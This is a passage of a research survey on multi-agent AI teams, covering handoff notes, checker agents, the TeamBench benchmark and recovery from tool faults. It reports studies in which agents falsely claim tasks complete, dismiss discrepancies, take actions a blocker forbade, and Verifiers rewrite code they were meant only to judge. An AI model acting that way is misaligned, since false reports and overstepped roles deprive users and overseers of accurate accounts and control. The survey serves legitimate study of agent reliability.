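A handoff note can also state the facts accurately without making clear what they require. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks with a blocker, a condition that must be met before an action is allowed. In one example, a reviewing agent found that a document needed security approval before anyone could send it. The handoff note mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document.

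Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 weakened notes to two executing agents, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. They then stated in the same notes that work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do meanwhile, and the agents chose no forbidden actions. In a related test with new notes, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while naming the missing approval reduced them only to 73.4%. Telling the agent to check its authorization, without changing the notes, reduced them to 1.6%.

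Sun and colleagues set up the conditions to weaken the blockers, so these rates don't estimate how often agents lose constraints in practice. For example, they asked for repeated compression, which weakened 97.2% of the blockers, but a single model response simulated all the stages. They also told the executing agents to treat the note as authoritative and not to treat mere caveats as a reason to stop, so an agent that acted on a softened note was largely following instructions.

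## Checking the team's own work before it is declared finished

The next agent can still repair a mistake after a handoff, but after the final check the work goes to the user. In the date repair, the checker can make two kinds of error. It can approve a repair that the grader rejects (a false accept), which sends broken software to customers. It can also refuse a repair that the grader would pass (a false reject), which wastes time and may lead the coder to break code that already worked.

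### Four ways to check a repair

The coder can reread its change with the whole conversation still in view. Another instance of the same model can read the change without that conversation, or an agent running on a different model can read it. Any of these agents can also run tests. An agent that only reads the code can give an opinion about what it will do, but running tests shows what it actually does in the cases somebody thought to test.

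*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) divides checks by a different model into those within a family, such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one, and those across families. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes the independence of a reviewer more generally, with four conditions:

- Context independence means that the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work.
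- Temporal independence means that it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- Structural independence means that it is not the author's subordinate, so it has less reason to defer.
- Model independence means that it runs on a different model, usually from another developer.

Song treats withholding the original request as a separate choice. A checker that never sees the bug report judges the code on its merits, but it can't know that the customer wants a blank value for an empty date.

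A check can meet all four conditions and still miss the errors the author makes. Suppose the coder gets 20% of its repairs wrong, and the checker misses 20% of the defects in code written by others. If the checker's misses are independent of the coder's errors, 4% of all repairs are both wrong and approved. If every wrong repair comes from a misread bug report and the checker misreads the same reports, it approves all the wrong repairs, and the figure rises to 20%. Tests can repeat the coder's errors too. A coder that wrongly treats an empty date as an error may write a test that expects that error, and its wrong code will pass.

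### Errors that author and checker share

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Song cites the paper's figure of about 60% on one leaderboard. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the figure may not apply to code review.

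Song's own experiment comes closer to a team's final check. It used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A fresh session of the same model scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, and the difference could be chance.

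Using a different model for the second review seemed to help. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of the Claude sessions also contain no raw model output, which weakens the evidence. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

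*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) supports the same conclusion about ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each reviewed both sets of drafts without running any code.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts reduced the number of correct solutions by about ten, which suggests that a different point of view was not what mattered most. No pairing did better than Claude working alone without review, so a team with access to both models would have gained nothing by using the weaker one as author or checker.

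A checker might also favour its own model's work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found one apparent case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Haiku's, though less often (63.4% and 64.2%). Much of the gap arose because Haiku favoured documented code. When the researchers normalized the code's style, no significant self-preference remained. Similarly, a checker that accepts its own model's mistakes may accept other models' mistakes just as readily. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of answers to questions about medical images, points out that a high rate of false accepts shows that author and checker share errors only if the checker accepts its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

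### Tests that the author wrote

Running tests should be less vulnerable to shared opinions, but its value depends heavily on who writes the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 coding requests. A single agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

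The agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Depending on the model, agents completed 66 to 84% of the requests. On average, 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. Later work got 14 to 33% of the failed tests to pass. A request that started from broken code was about twice as likely to fail.

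The models could not make up for this by reviewing the work either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished implementation was correct, without saying who wrote it, they were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To estimate how much a dependable check would help, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent one message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one attempt at repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. The repairs also broke working tests, and the share of chains where this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Because the message came from the hidden tests, the agents were getting help from the grader rather than validating their own work.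 Still, the result suggests that agents would leave most of their mistakes unfixed even if a check always told them correctly that their work had failed.

### False claims of completion

An agent usually ends its run with a report, and a checker in a team may read that report before examining the work. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a desktop computer, the agent ended 64 of 71 failed runs (90%) by claiming that the task was complete. For robot tasks, *RUIBench* (2026) reports corresponding rates of 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex, two commercial coding agents.

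These figures are shares of failed runs, so they don't give the chance that a claim of success is false. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, reports every success, and claims success in 90% of its failures. Out of 100 runs, it claims success in 98, and 18 of those claims are false. If it completed only 30% of its tasks, 63 of its 93 claims would be false.

The rate of false success claims also depends on how the test is designed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, false success claims made up only 15.0% of failed attempts for an agent using Astra and 34.2% and 26.8% for two using Claude Opus. These agents had to state whether they had succeeded, which may have prompted more honest reports. Many runs also reached a budget limit before the agent could claim anything, so *CodeActionBench* counts missing claims separately from wrong ones.

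Agents make some false claims because they don't check their results. In RUIBench, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. A fresh judge shown only the last images the agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents usually had evidence that their claims were false. Reporting failed movements to the agent helped only a little, because a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still not complete the task.

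*DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents working across several devices, describes a related confusion in which agents treat issuing an action or seeing a plausible screen as proof that the result exists. In the date repair, the coder might run the command that saves its patch, see no error message, and report the patch as saved without opening the file.

Other agents check their work against the wrong standard. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it studied (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a branch that the requested change did not use, and reported "Done". In a real session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a feature again, item by item. The agent reported that all 10 items were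 in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column.

An agent can also see the problem and explain it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed command-line tasks by an agent running on Kimi K3, and in every one the closing report stated that the agent had verified each requirement. In three of them the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test. The grader failed all three on exactly the item that the agent had dismissed. (Inventing results after a tool breaks is a separate fault, since there the agent has no real observation to misjudge.)

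Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions. Nine reports conflicted with those actions, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the recorded actions. A team could therefore act on an admission at once and check only the claims of success.

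### Three roles with separate permissions

In most agent teams, only the instructions tell the checker to check. Nothing stops it from rewriting the code and approving its own version. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, closed this gap by putting each role in a separate container, so that the operating system controls what each agent can read, change and run. (Yubin Kim also led the earlier study of scaling agent systems.)

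| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | reads | no access | reads |
| Short brief | reads | reads | no access |
| Code and other files | no access | reads and edits | reads |
| Executor's test logs | no access | reads and writes | reads |
| Commands and tests | cannot run | runs | cannot run |
| Sign-off file | cannot write | cannot write | writes |

The Planner, Executor and Verifier can all exchange messages. The Planner has to tell the Executor what the brief leaves out, and the Verifier records the verdict in the sign-off file. If the date repair worked this way, only the Planner and Verifier would know at the start that the customer wants a blank value. The Verifier could read the Executor's logs but could not rerun a test. TeamBench therefore measures how well models check work by inspection, without rerunning tests, which is often the best way to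 check software.

The benchmark has 851 task templates, which expand to 931 tasks with different values and file contents. Of the templates, 650 come from GitHub bug reports. For another 161, the researchers put critical constraints only in the full requirements, so that an Executor working from the brief and the files can't discover them. A script grades every task, giving a partial score from 0 to 1 for the checks that succeed and a pass only if all of them do.

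Kim and colleagues compare five conditions:

- Solo is a single agent with the full requirements and every tool.
- Restricted is a single agent with the Executor's tools but without the full requirements.
- Full Team has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier.
- Team, No Plan removes the Planner.
- Team, No Evaluate removes the Verifier.

### The Teamwork Necessity Index

The Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) measures how much of the loss from hiding the requirements a team makes good. If S is the score in each condition,

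TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) / max(0.05, S_solo − S_restricted).

A value of 0 means the team did no better than the agent without the requirements, and 1 means it did as well as the agent with everything. The 0.05 prevents division by a tiny number, and the researchers summarize the index only for tasks where the gap between Solo and Restricted is larger than 0.05.

One task involves a project in three programming languages whose files exist in several conflicting layouts. Only the full requirements say which layout is correct. The Restricted agent picked the wrong one and scored 0.10. The Solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00 after its Verifier had rejected two broken attempts. The index is

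TNI = (1.00 − 0.10) / (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.90 / 0.35 ≈ 2.57.

The paper prints 2.00 for this task, which does not follow from its own scores and formula.

The index is most useful for measuring how well information gets through a team when policy or security prevents any single agent from having it all. It is easy to mistake for the size of the team's advantage. If Solo scores 0.16, Restricted 0.10 and the team 0.28, the TNI is 3, yet the team beats Solo by only 0.12. The index is also a weak indicator of whether teamwork was necessary, since a TNI of 1 means that one agent with full access would have done equally well.

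### What an approval is worth

To measure the Verifiers, Kim and colleagues assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles in all 27 possible ways. Each arrangement attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 have both a Verifier's verdict and a grader's score.

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
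| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that the grader rejected. The remaining 942 runs have no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. This assumes that all 942 submissions were wrong, and any correct ones would raise the rate. A timeout also isn't a successful check, so 49.4% is the better measure of a Verifier's judgement. The 22.3% figure estimates how often a wrong submission leaves the team with the Verifier's approval.

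What an approval tells the user depends on how often the submissions are correct in the first place. Take 1,000 submissions, of which 350 are correct, and a Verifier with 49.4% false accepts and 19% false rejects, slightly above the worst rate in the table. It approves 81% of the correct ones, or about 284, and 49.4% of the 650 wrong ones, or about 321. Of the 605 it approves, 47% are correct:

0.35 × 0.81 / (0.35 × 0.81 + 0.65 × 0.494) ≈ 0.47.

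An approved submission is still more likely to be wrong than right. With the average false-reject rate of 6.6%, the chance that it is correct rises only to about 50%, because false accepts cause nearly all the harm. Rejections are more trustworthy. In the actual runs, 95% of rejected submissions were wrong, while only 43% of approved ones were correct.

Kim and colleagues found three patterns in the false accepts. Some Verifiers approved the work without opening the Executor's evidence, which was most common with Haiku. Others repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished, which was most common with Gemini. Others again tried to edit the code when they should have judged it. (MAST, a general list of the ways in which agent teams fail, also includes missing and incorrect verification.)

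All three Verifiers are small, inexpensive models, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform. The published results are broken down by Verifier but not by pairing, so they don't show whether Haiku is more lenient with another Haiku's work.

Some of the false accepts may be the grader's mistakes. In an audit of 90 tasks, the researchers found a grader-accepted solution for only 58. On the 57 tasks that met all the applicable audit standards, the false-accept rate was 38.7%. The researchers also asked three models to judge 285 runs. When the prompt included the grader's verdict, the models largely agreed (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Without the verdict, kappa fell to 0.07. Agreement among checkers is therefore poor evidence if they have all read the same verdict.

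### Where the team gained and lost

On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points out of 100. Adding a Planner to the other two roles raised it by 2.4. The complete team beat Solo by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

Checking can make a team's work worse, as it did on a bug in Django. The team without a Verifier scored 0.33, while the Full Team scored 0.25 because its Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard and the Executor broke a working test while adding it. The Verifier was Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest false-accept and false-reject rates of the three Verifiers, so another model might make fewer such mistakes.

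The average difference is small because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by Solo score and divided them into five equal groups. The team gained 15.7 points in the lowest group, where Solo scored at most 0.22, and 8.8 points in the next. It lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points in each of the other three. Kim and colleagues conclude that planning helps where a single agent can't get started, and that the Verifier's interventions spoil work that was nearly finished.

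The grouping can produce part of this pattern. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 on each of two tasks, but in one run it happens to score 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. A second solo run would score 0.5 on each task on average, so the agent would appear to gain 0.3 where it was weak and lose 0.3 where it was strong. Kim and colleagues sort the tasks by the same Solo scores that they then subtract from the team's scores. Sorting by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with another set would show how much of the effect is real.

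### Roles set by instructions alone

Kim and colleagues also tested whether enforced permissions matter, using 25 tasks and models from three developers. Teams passed 42.7% of runs when roles were set only by instructions and 40.5% when roles were enforced. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the samples of about 150 runs are too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

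The traces differed much more. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only instructions prohibited it and 72 times when the restriction was enforced. If two teams had the same pass rate, that score would not show whether a Verifier had checked the work or rewritten it.

Enforcement didn't make agents keep to their roles overall. Cases of the Executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416, and the share of turns that broke a role's rules hardly changed (6.4% and 6.2%). It seems that when the Verifier could no longer take over the coding, the Executor took over more of the planning.

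### Lost requirements and unstable rankings

A likely reason for the extra planning is that the Planner's information often went unused. Across 792 runs of 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, while the Executor's commands, files and tool results contained 24%. In an average run, 21% of the critical terms the Planner passed on appeared in the Executor's work, and in half the runs 13% or less did. These figures are lower limits on how much of the Planner's information the Executor used, because it can follow an instruction without repeating its words. For example, an Executor told to "return a blank value" may write a pair of quotation marks.

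Of the 27 arrangements, the one with a Gemini Planner and Haiku in the other two roles had the highest pass rate, 26.7%. It cost $20.52 for 75 runs, about half as much as the all-Haiku team, which cost $39.58 and had a pass rate of 22.7%. But the two teams differed by only three passes, 20 against 17. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different task values, the order of the arrangements changed almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.28 (1 would mean the same order). The accuracy ranking is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a team, though the cost difference is large enough to take seriously.

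### People in the same roles

Eighteen people took part in 40 sessions with the same tasks and role boundaries. Some worked alone, some with two agents, and some in teams of three.

| | Sessions | Median time | Median actions | Approved by the Verifier | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 | no verdict recorded | 1 |
| One person, two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 | 16 | 4 |
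| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 | 11 | 0 |

People working with agents mostly approved the result within minutes. Human teams spent much longer exchanging information, and they most often blamed their difficulties on time pressure, followed by missing information. Only 4 of 32 survey responses mentioned missed verification, which Kim and colleagues contrast with the agents' high rate of false accepts.

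The regrading doesn't support the contrast, since the human Verifiers approved all 11 team submissions and none passed when regraded. Some may have deserved to pass, because the grader could not fully reproduce one of the test environments, and the median partial score was 0.83. Even so, people who miss a defect don't know they have missed it, which may better explain the survey answers.

### The missing sign-off file

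The sign-off file also makes it harder to compare teams with single agents. The default grader fails a run if this file is missing, even when the work is correct. Writing it is the Verifier's main job in a team, but a Solo agent has to write it after doing everything else, and several strong models regularly left it out.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reanalysed TeamBench's published runs for six models on 28 tasks. Under the default grader, the pass rate was 35.4% for teams and 15.9% for fully informed single agents. Counting runs that failed only on the sign-off as passes raised the rates to 36.0% and 31.1%. The teams' lead fell from 19.5 percentage points to 4.9 and was no longer statistically significant, so about three quarters of their apparent advantage came from the sign-off requirement.

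TeamBench's leaderboard already uses the more lenient rule, and the researchers published both verdicts for each run. Heng's correction therefore applies to the default grader's results, not to the leaderboard. The correction is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that the team had no significant average advantage.

The leaderboard still contains results that are hard to explain. The table gives pass rates on 90 tasks for five of its 13 models.

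| Model | Solo | Restricted | No Evaluate | Full Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

Kim and colleagues cite Sonnet's gain of 20 points over Solo as an example of a team helping a weak single agent. But Sonnet working alone without the full requirements scored as well as the team. Taking information away from an agent shouldn't more than triple its pass rate, and adding a Planner shouldn't cut Haiku's from 31.1% to 1.1%. Missing sign-offs can't have caused these results if the researchers applied the lenient rule as described. The largest team gains on the leaderboard are therefore measured against Solo scores that look too low.

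Heng also reaches the opposite conclusion about the Verifier from Kim and colleagues, who found that removing it raised the partial score. In the runs Heng reanalysed, removing it lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 percentage points. Both results can be true because the pass rate and the average score can move in opposite directions. With Kimi K2 and structured notes in HSC-Bench, for example, the pass rate rose while the average score fell. The effect also depends on the model. On the leaderboard, removing the Verifier raised the pass rate for Gemini 3 Flash, the only model in the partial-score experiment, but lowered it for six of the nine models whose full teams passed more than 15% of tasks. Heng calls the reanalysis descriptive because the conditions also differed in how much computation they used.

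In a new experiment, Heng ran a more recent model, gpt-6-sol, on a TeamBench task that requires writing tests from a specification. Ordinary teams produced a bad sign-off in all five runs. Teams using a harness that accepted a sign-off only if a visible check passed when rerun produced a bad one in two of five. The harness also enforced a limit on commands, so the improvement can't be credited to the rerun alone.

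## Recovery of one agent from its own errors and from failed tools

A check that rejects a repair is useful only if an agent can then correct the repair. Most tests of recovery involve a single agent that has to deal with its own mistakes, tools that stop working, or files that an earlier attempt left in a bad state.

### From an error to a finished task

Duan and colleagues describe an agent searching for flights from Seattle. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed the airport code there. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8 to resume the search.

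The error in this run was the wrong selection at step 3. Detection came at step 5 and local recovery at step 8. A failure would have been a wrong or missing result for the user, while task completion means that the agent finished the whole job correctly. Each of these can occur without the next:

- An error need not cause a failure. The agent typed in the wrong place but could still find the right flights.
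- A failure can go undetected. An agent that leaves the departure field on its default city may report those prices as prices from Seattle.
- Detection need not lead to local recovery. The agent may see that the departure field is empty and keep clicking in the wrong place.
- Local recovery need not lead to task completion. The agent may enter Seattle correctly and then search for the wrong date.

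### Errors in ordinary runs

ReInBench is a dataset of 1,259 traces in which Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors. The errors arose naturally, without anyone breaking a tool on purpose, and the agents resolved about half of them.

Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first marked the errors independently. For each error they wrote a recovery criterion, an observable state showing that the error or the obstacle it caused was gone. In the flight search, this might be a departure field that contains Seattle. An agent has recovered at the first step where the trace meets the criterion. Failed attempts to correct an error count as part of that error, but an error that returns after a recovery counts as a new one. Three researchers checked every annotation and reread the whole trace when the two models disagreed. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their judgement.

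| Tasks and model | Errors | Recovered | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 320 |
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 117 |
| Desktop, Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 106 |
| Desktop, all three | 1,202 | 659 (54.8%) | 543 |
| Web, GPT-5 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 135 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but Kimi made fewer errors in a similar number of runs and left fewer unresolved.

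The lower recovery rate on Web tasks doesn't show that Web errors are harder to fix. These tasks used a different model and harness, and their traces have no screenshots. Annotators could confirm a recovery only from later text feedback or data about the page, so they may have missed some.

When agents recovered from an error, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks, though the slowest recovery took 78. All three desktop models had a median of two on the tasks they shared. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after it began. The recovery medians leave out errors that agents never resolved, so they don't show how long a user should wait before stepping in.

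After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked earlier in the run. Some types of error may also simply be easy, so that an agent that fixes one would fix the next without remembering anything. The comparison pairs each recovered error with every later one, so long runs have a large influence on the result. A run with ten errors, each resolved before the next began, contributes 45 pairs.

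### Recovered errors and finished tasks

Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved some, and 20.6% where they resolved none. They therefore often failed even after resolving every error, and sometimes succeeded without resolving any.

Partial recovery seems to bring no benefit, but the runs with partial recovery were probably harder on average, which could hide a benefit. A run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

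Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports a similar association for eight models on command-line tasks. Passed runs had 2.09 errors on average and failed runs 2.71, but agents in passed runs recovered from 95.0% of their errors, compared with an average of 71.9% in ReInBench's successful runs. A language model labelled the errors in Snorkel AI's runs, which include missing commands and failed network lookups. Such errors usually produce a message, which may be why agents resolved so many of them. The 95.0% rate is weak evidence that recovery causes success, since a run is unlikely to pass with a serious error unresolved.

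### Retrying, undoing, rerouting and stopping

An agent can respond to a problem in four main ways. In the date repair, where the test tool stops responding, the coder could:

- retry by running the tests again;
- undo by restoring any files that the interrupted test run changed;
- take another route by running the tests with a different program;
- stop and report honestly that the patch is untested.

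The right choice depends partly on how long the fault lasts. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of persistence. A transient fault, such as a momentary loss of connection, soon disappears by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, affects every call until somebody fixes it.

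Retrying works well against transient faults. If each retry has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three retries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If the fault is permanent, every retry fails. If it is intermittent, three quick retries may all fall within the same burst of failures, so waiting between retries matters more than increasing their number.

The agent usually has to guess whether a fault is brief or lasting. A "permission denied" message suggests a lasting problem and a timeout suggests a brief one, but a timeout can also come from a server that has shut down for good. If repeating the action does no harm, retrying once or twice before trying another route is a reasonable compromise.

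### Tools that fail on purpose

Researchers can control the kind and timing of a fault by injecting it, or deliberately causing it, during a run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults into simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tools, and tested agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In the setting with faults, 15 to 20% of tool calls went wrong.

An agent using ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). An agent using Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures before continuing, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

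Gupta also tested each fault type separately. Agents passed 79 of 80 runs (98.75%) with only timeouts and 75 of 80 (93.75%) with only rate limits, where a server refuses requests because it has received too many. Rate limits may well be harder, since an immediate retry can hit the same limit, but a difference of four runs is little evidence of that. Both models are also much older than current frontier models.

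### The mixture of faults in MCP-Injector

Iannillo and colleagues tried to inject a realistic mixture of faults into tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and can alter, delay or withhold a tool's answer, or replace it with an error.

To choose the mixture of faults, Iannillo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects. In the resulting profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. People are more likely to report a problem that persists, so transient faults are probably more common in practice. They therefore describe the mixture as a stress test.

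The experiment used 25 tasks, three harnesses and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, 20B and 120B. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them, a drop of 60%. Crashed and timed-out runs counted as zero, but excluding those runs still left a drop of 57%. Most faults were permanent, so some tasks may have had no working alternative, and a low score on those doesn't necessarily reflect poor recovery.

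Under faults, the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (estimated difference −0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). The interval is wide enough that a substantial advantage from size remains possible. The larger model completed fewer runs without crashing or timing out (91.1% against 95.6%), but its answers in those runs scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26).

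The harness affected which response agents chose. In a harness that made a new plan every round, agents usually switched to another tool after a failure. In the LangChain and OpenAI harnesses, they more often stopped calling tools and answered with the information they had. Sometimes the answer came from the model's memory alone. In one LangChain run, the larger model converted units without any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Answers from memory alone were nearly as common in runs without faults (21 of 450) as in runs with them (27 of 450), so most were not attempts to recover.

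Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred (0.5%) were transient or intermittent, compared with a planned 8.7%. Permanent faults recurred on every later call they applied to, while intermittent faults rarely took effect under the schedule. The study therefore provides evidence about lasting faults but almost no evidence about whether agents retry sensibly when a fault is brief.

### Visible errors and plausible wrong data

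In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the persistence and visibility of tool faults separately. A visible fault returns an error message, while a hidden one returns correctly formatted data with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock.

The ToolMaze benchmark has 400 tasks, each with a complete list of valid tool sequences and a fault planned for a particular step. Of these tasks, 100 have no alternative route, so the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop. Among runs in which the agent encountered a fault, the recovery rate is the share in which it retried successfully, took a valid alternative or stopped for good reason. This rate is separate from task completion.

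The table shows average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions warned the agents that tools might fail and outlined what to do if they did. The lower row is derived from the published differences between visible and hidden faults.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible but wrong data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

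Agents recovered less often from a hidden transient fault than from a visible permanent one, even though a single retry would have fixed the transient fault. An agent has no reason to retry if it accepts the answer it received.

The warning greatly increased success rates when tools failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks without faults. With a visible transient fault, it completed 49.0% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With a hidden transient fault, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. These models could often recover, but did so much less often without the warning. The fault-free runs did not include the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning also makes agents distrust correct data or waste calls on checking it.

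Zhu, Ma and colleagues also argue that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. Across six open-weight models, they estimate that a tenfold increase in size adds 17.85 percentage points to task success without faults but only 4.88 to the recovery rate. However, the models come from several developers and differ in more than size. The two Qwen3.5 models had almost identical success rates without faults (42.0% and 41.5%), though one is about 11 times the size of the other. Without the warning, the larger one recovered somewhat more often from visible permanent faults (28.4% against 22.9%). The trend across the six models may therefore have little to do with size itself.

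### When the action may already have happened

Retrying is riskier when an action changes something outside the agent. Suppose the coder asks a server to open a change request for its patch and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The coder can't tell from its own record whether the server acted on the message. If the message never arrived, the coder should retry. If the server opened the change request and only the reply was lost, retrying creates a duplicate.

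An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is naturally idempotent, while adding a comment is not. A harness can make other operations safe to repeat by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, if the receiving system recognizes the identifier and ignores duplicates.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a harness that records each intended action before sending it, attaches an identifier, and checks with the receiving system after a crash. Xu then interrupted the harness at chosen moments and compared it with simpler versions. In 200 comparable cases of a crash or a repeated request, each simpler version performed the action more than once in 117 cases, and the full version in none.

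Preventing duplicates did not establish whether the action had happened. When Xu kept the identifiers but switched off the check with the receiving system, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome was unknown after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, so the harness could not safely report success or continue. With the check switched on, it resolved all 100. Recovery in this situation therefore requires checking with the outside system, because a cautious retry or a better guess by the model cannot replace that check.

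Duplication also depended on the type of action. In later tests where the reply was lost or delayed, the simpler versions always repeated actions that added an alert or updated a ticket. They never repeated a change that the receiving system allowed only from a particular earlier state, because the first attempt had already changed that state. A service can therefore prevent some duplicates even if the agent and its harness do not.

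The full harness processed about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. It also left actions unresolved in 75 of 100 trials where it could not save its evidence, because it did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence.

Xu replayed 96 stored responses from two models, with no live model, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, so the experiment tests the harness rather than an agent's judgement. The trials reuse only 24 cases, and Xu wrote both the harness and the simpler versions. The zero duplicates show that this design can avoid repeating actions when the service is cooperative, but the experiment doesn't measure how often deployed agents repeat them.

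### Made-up and incomplete answers

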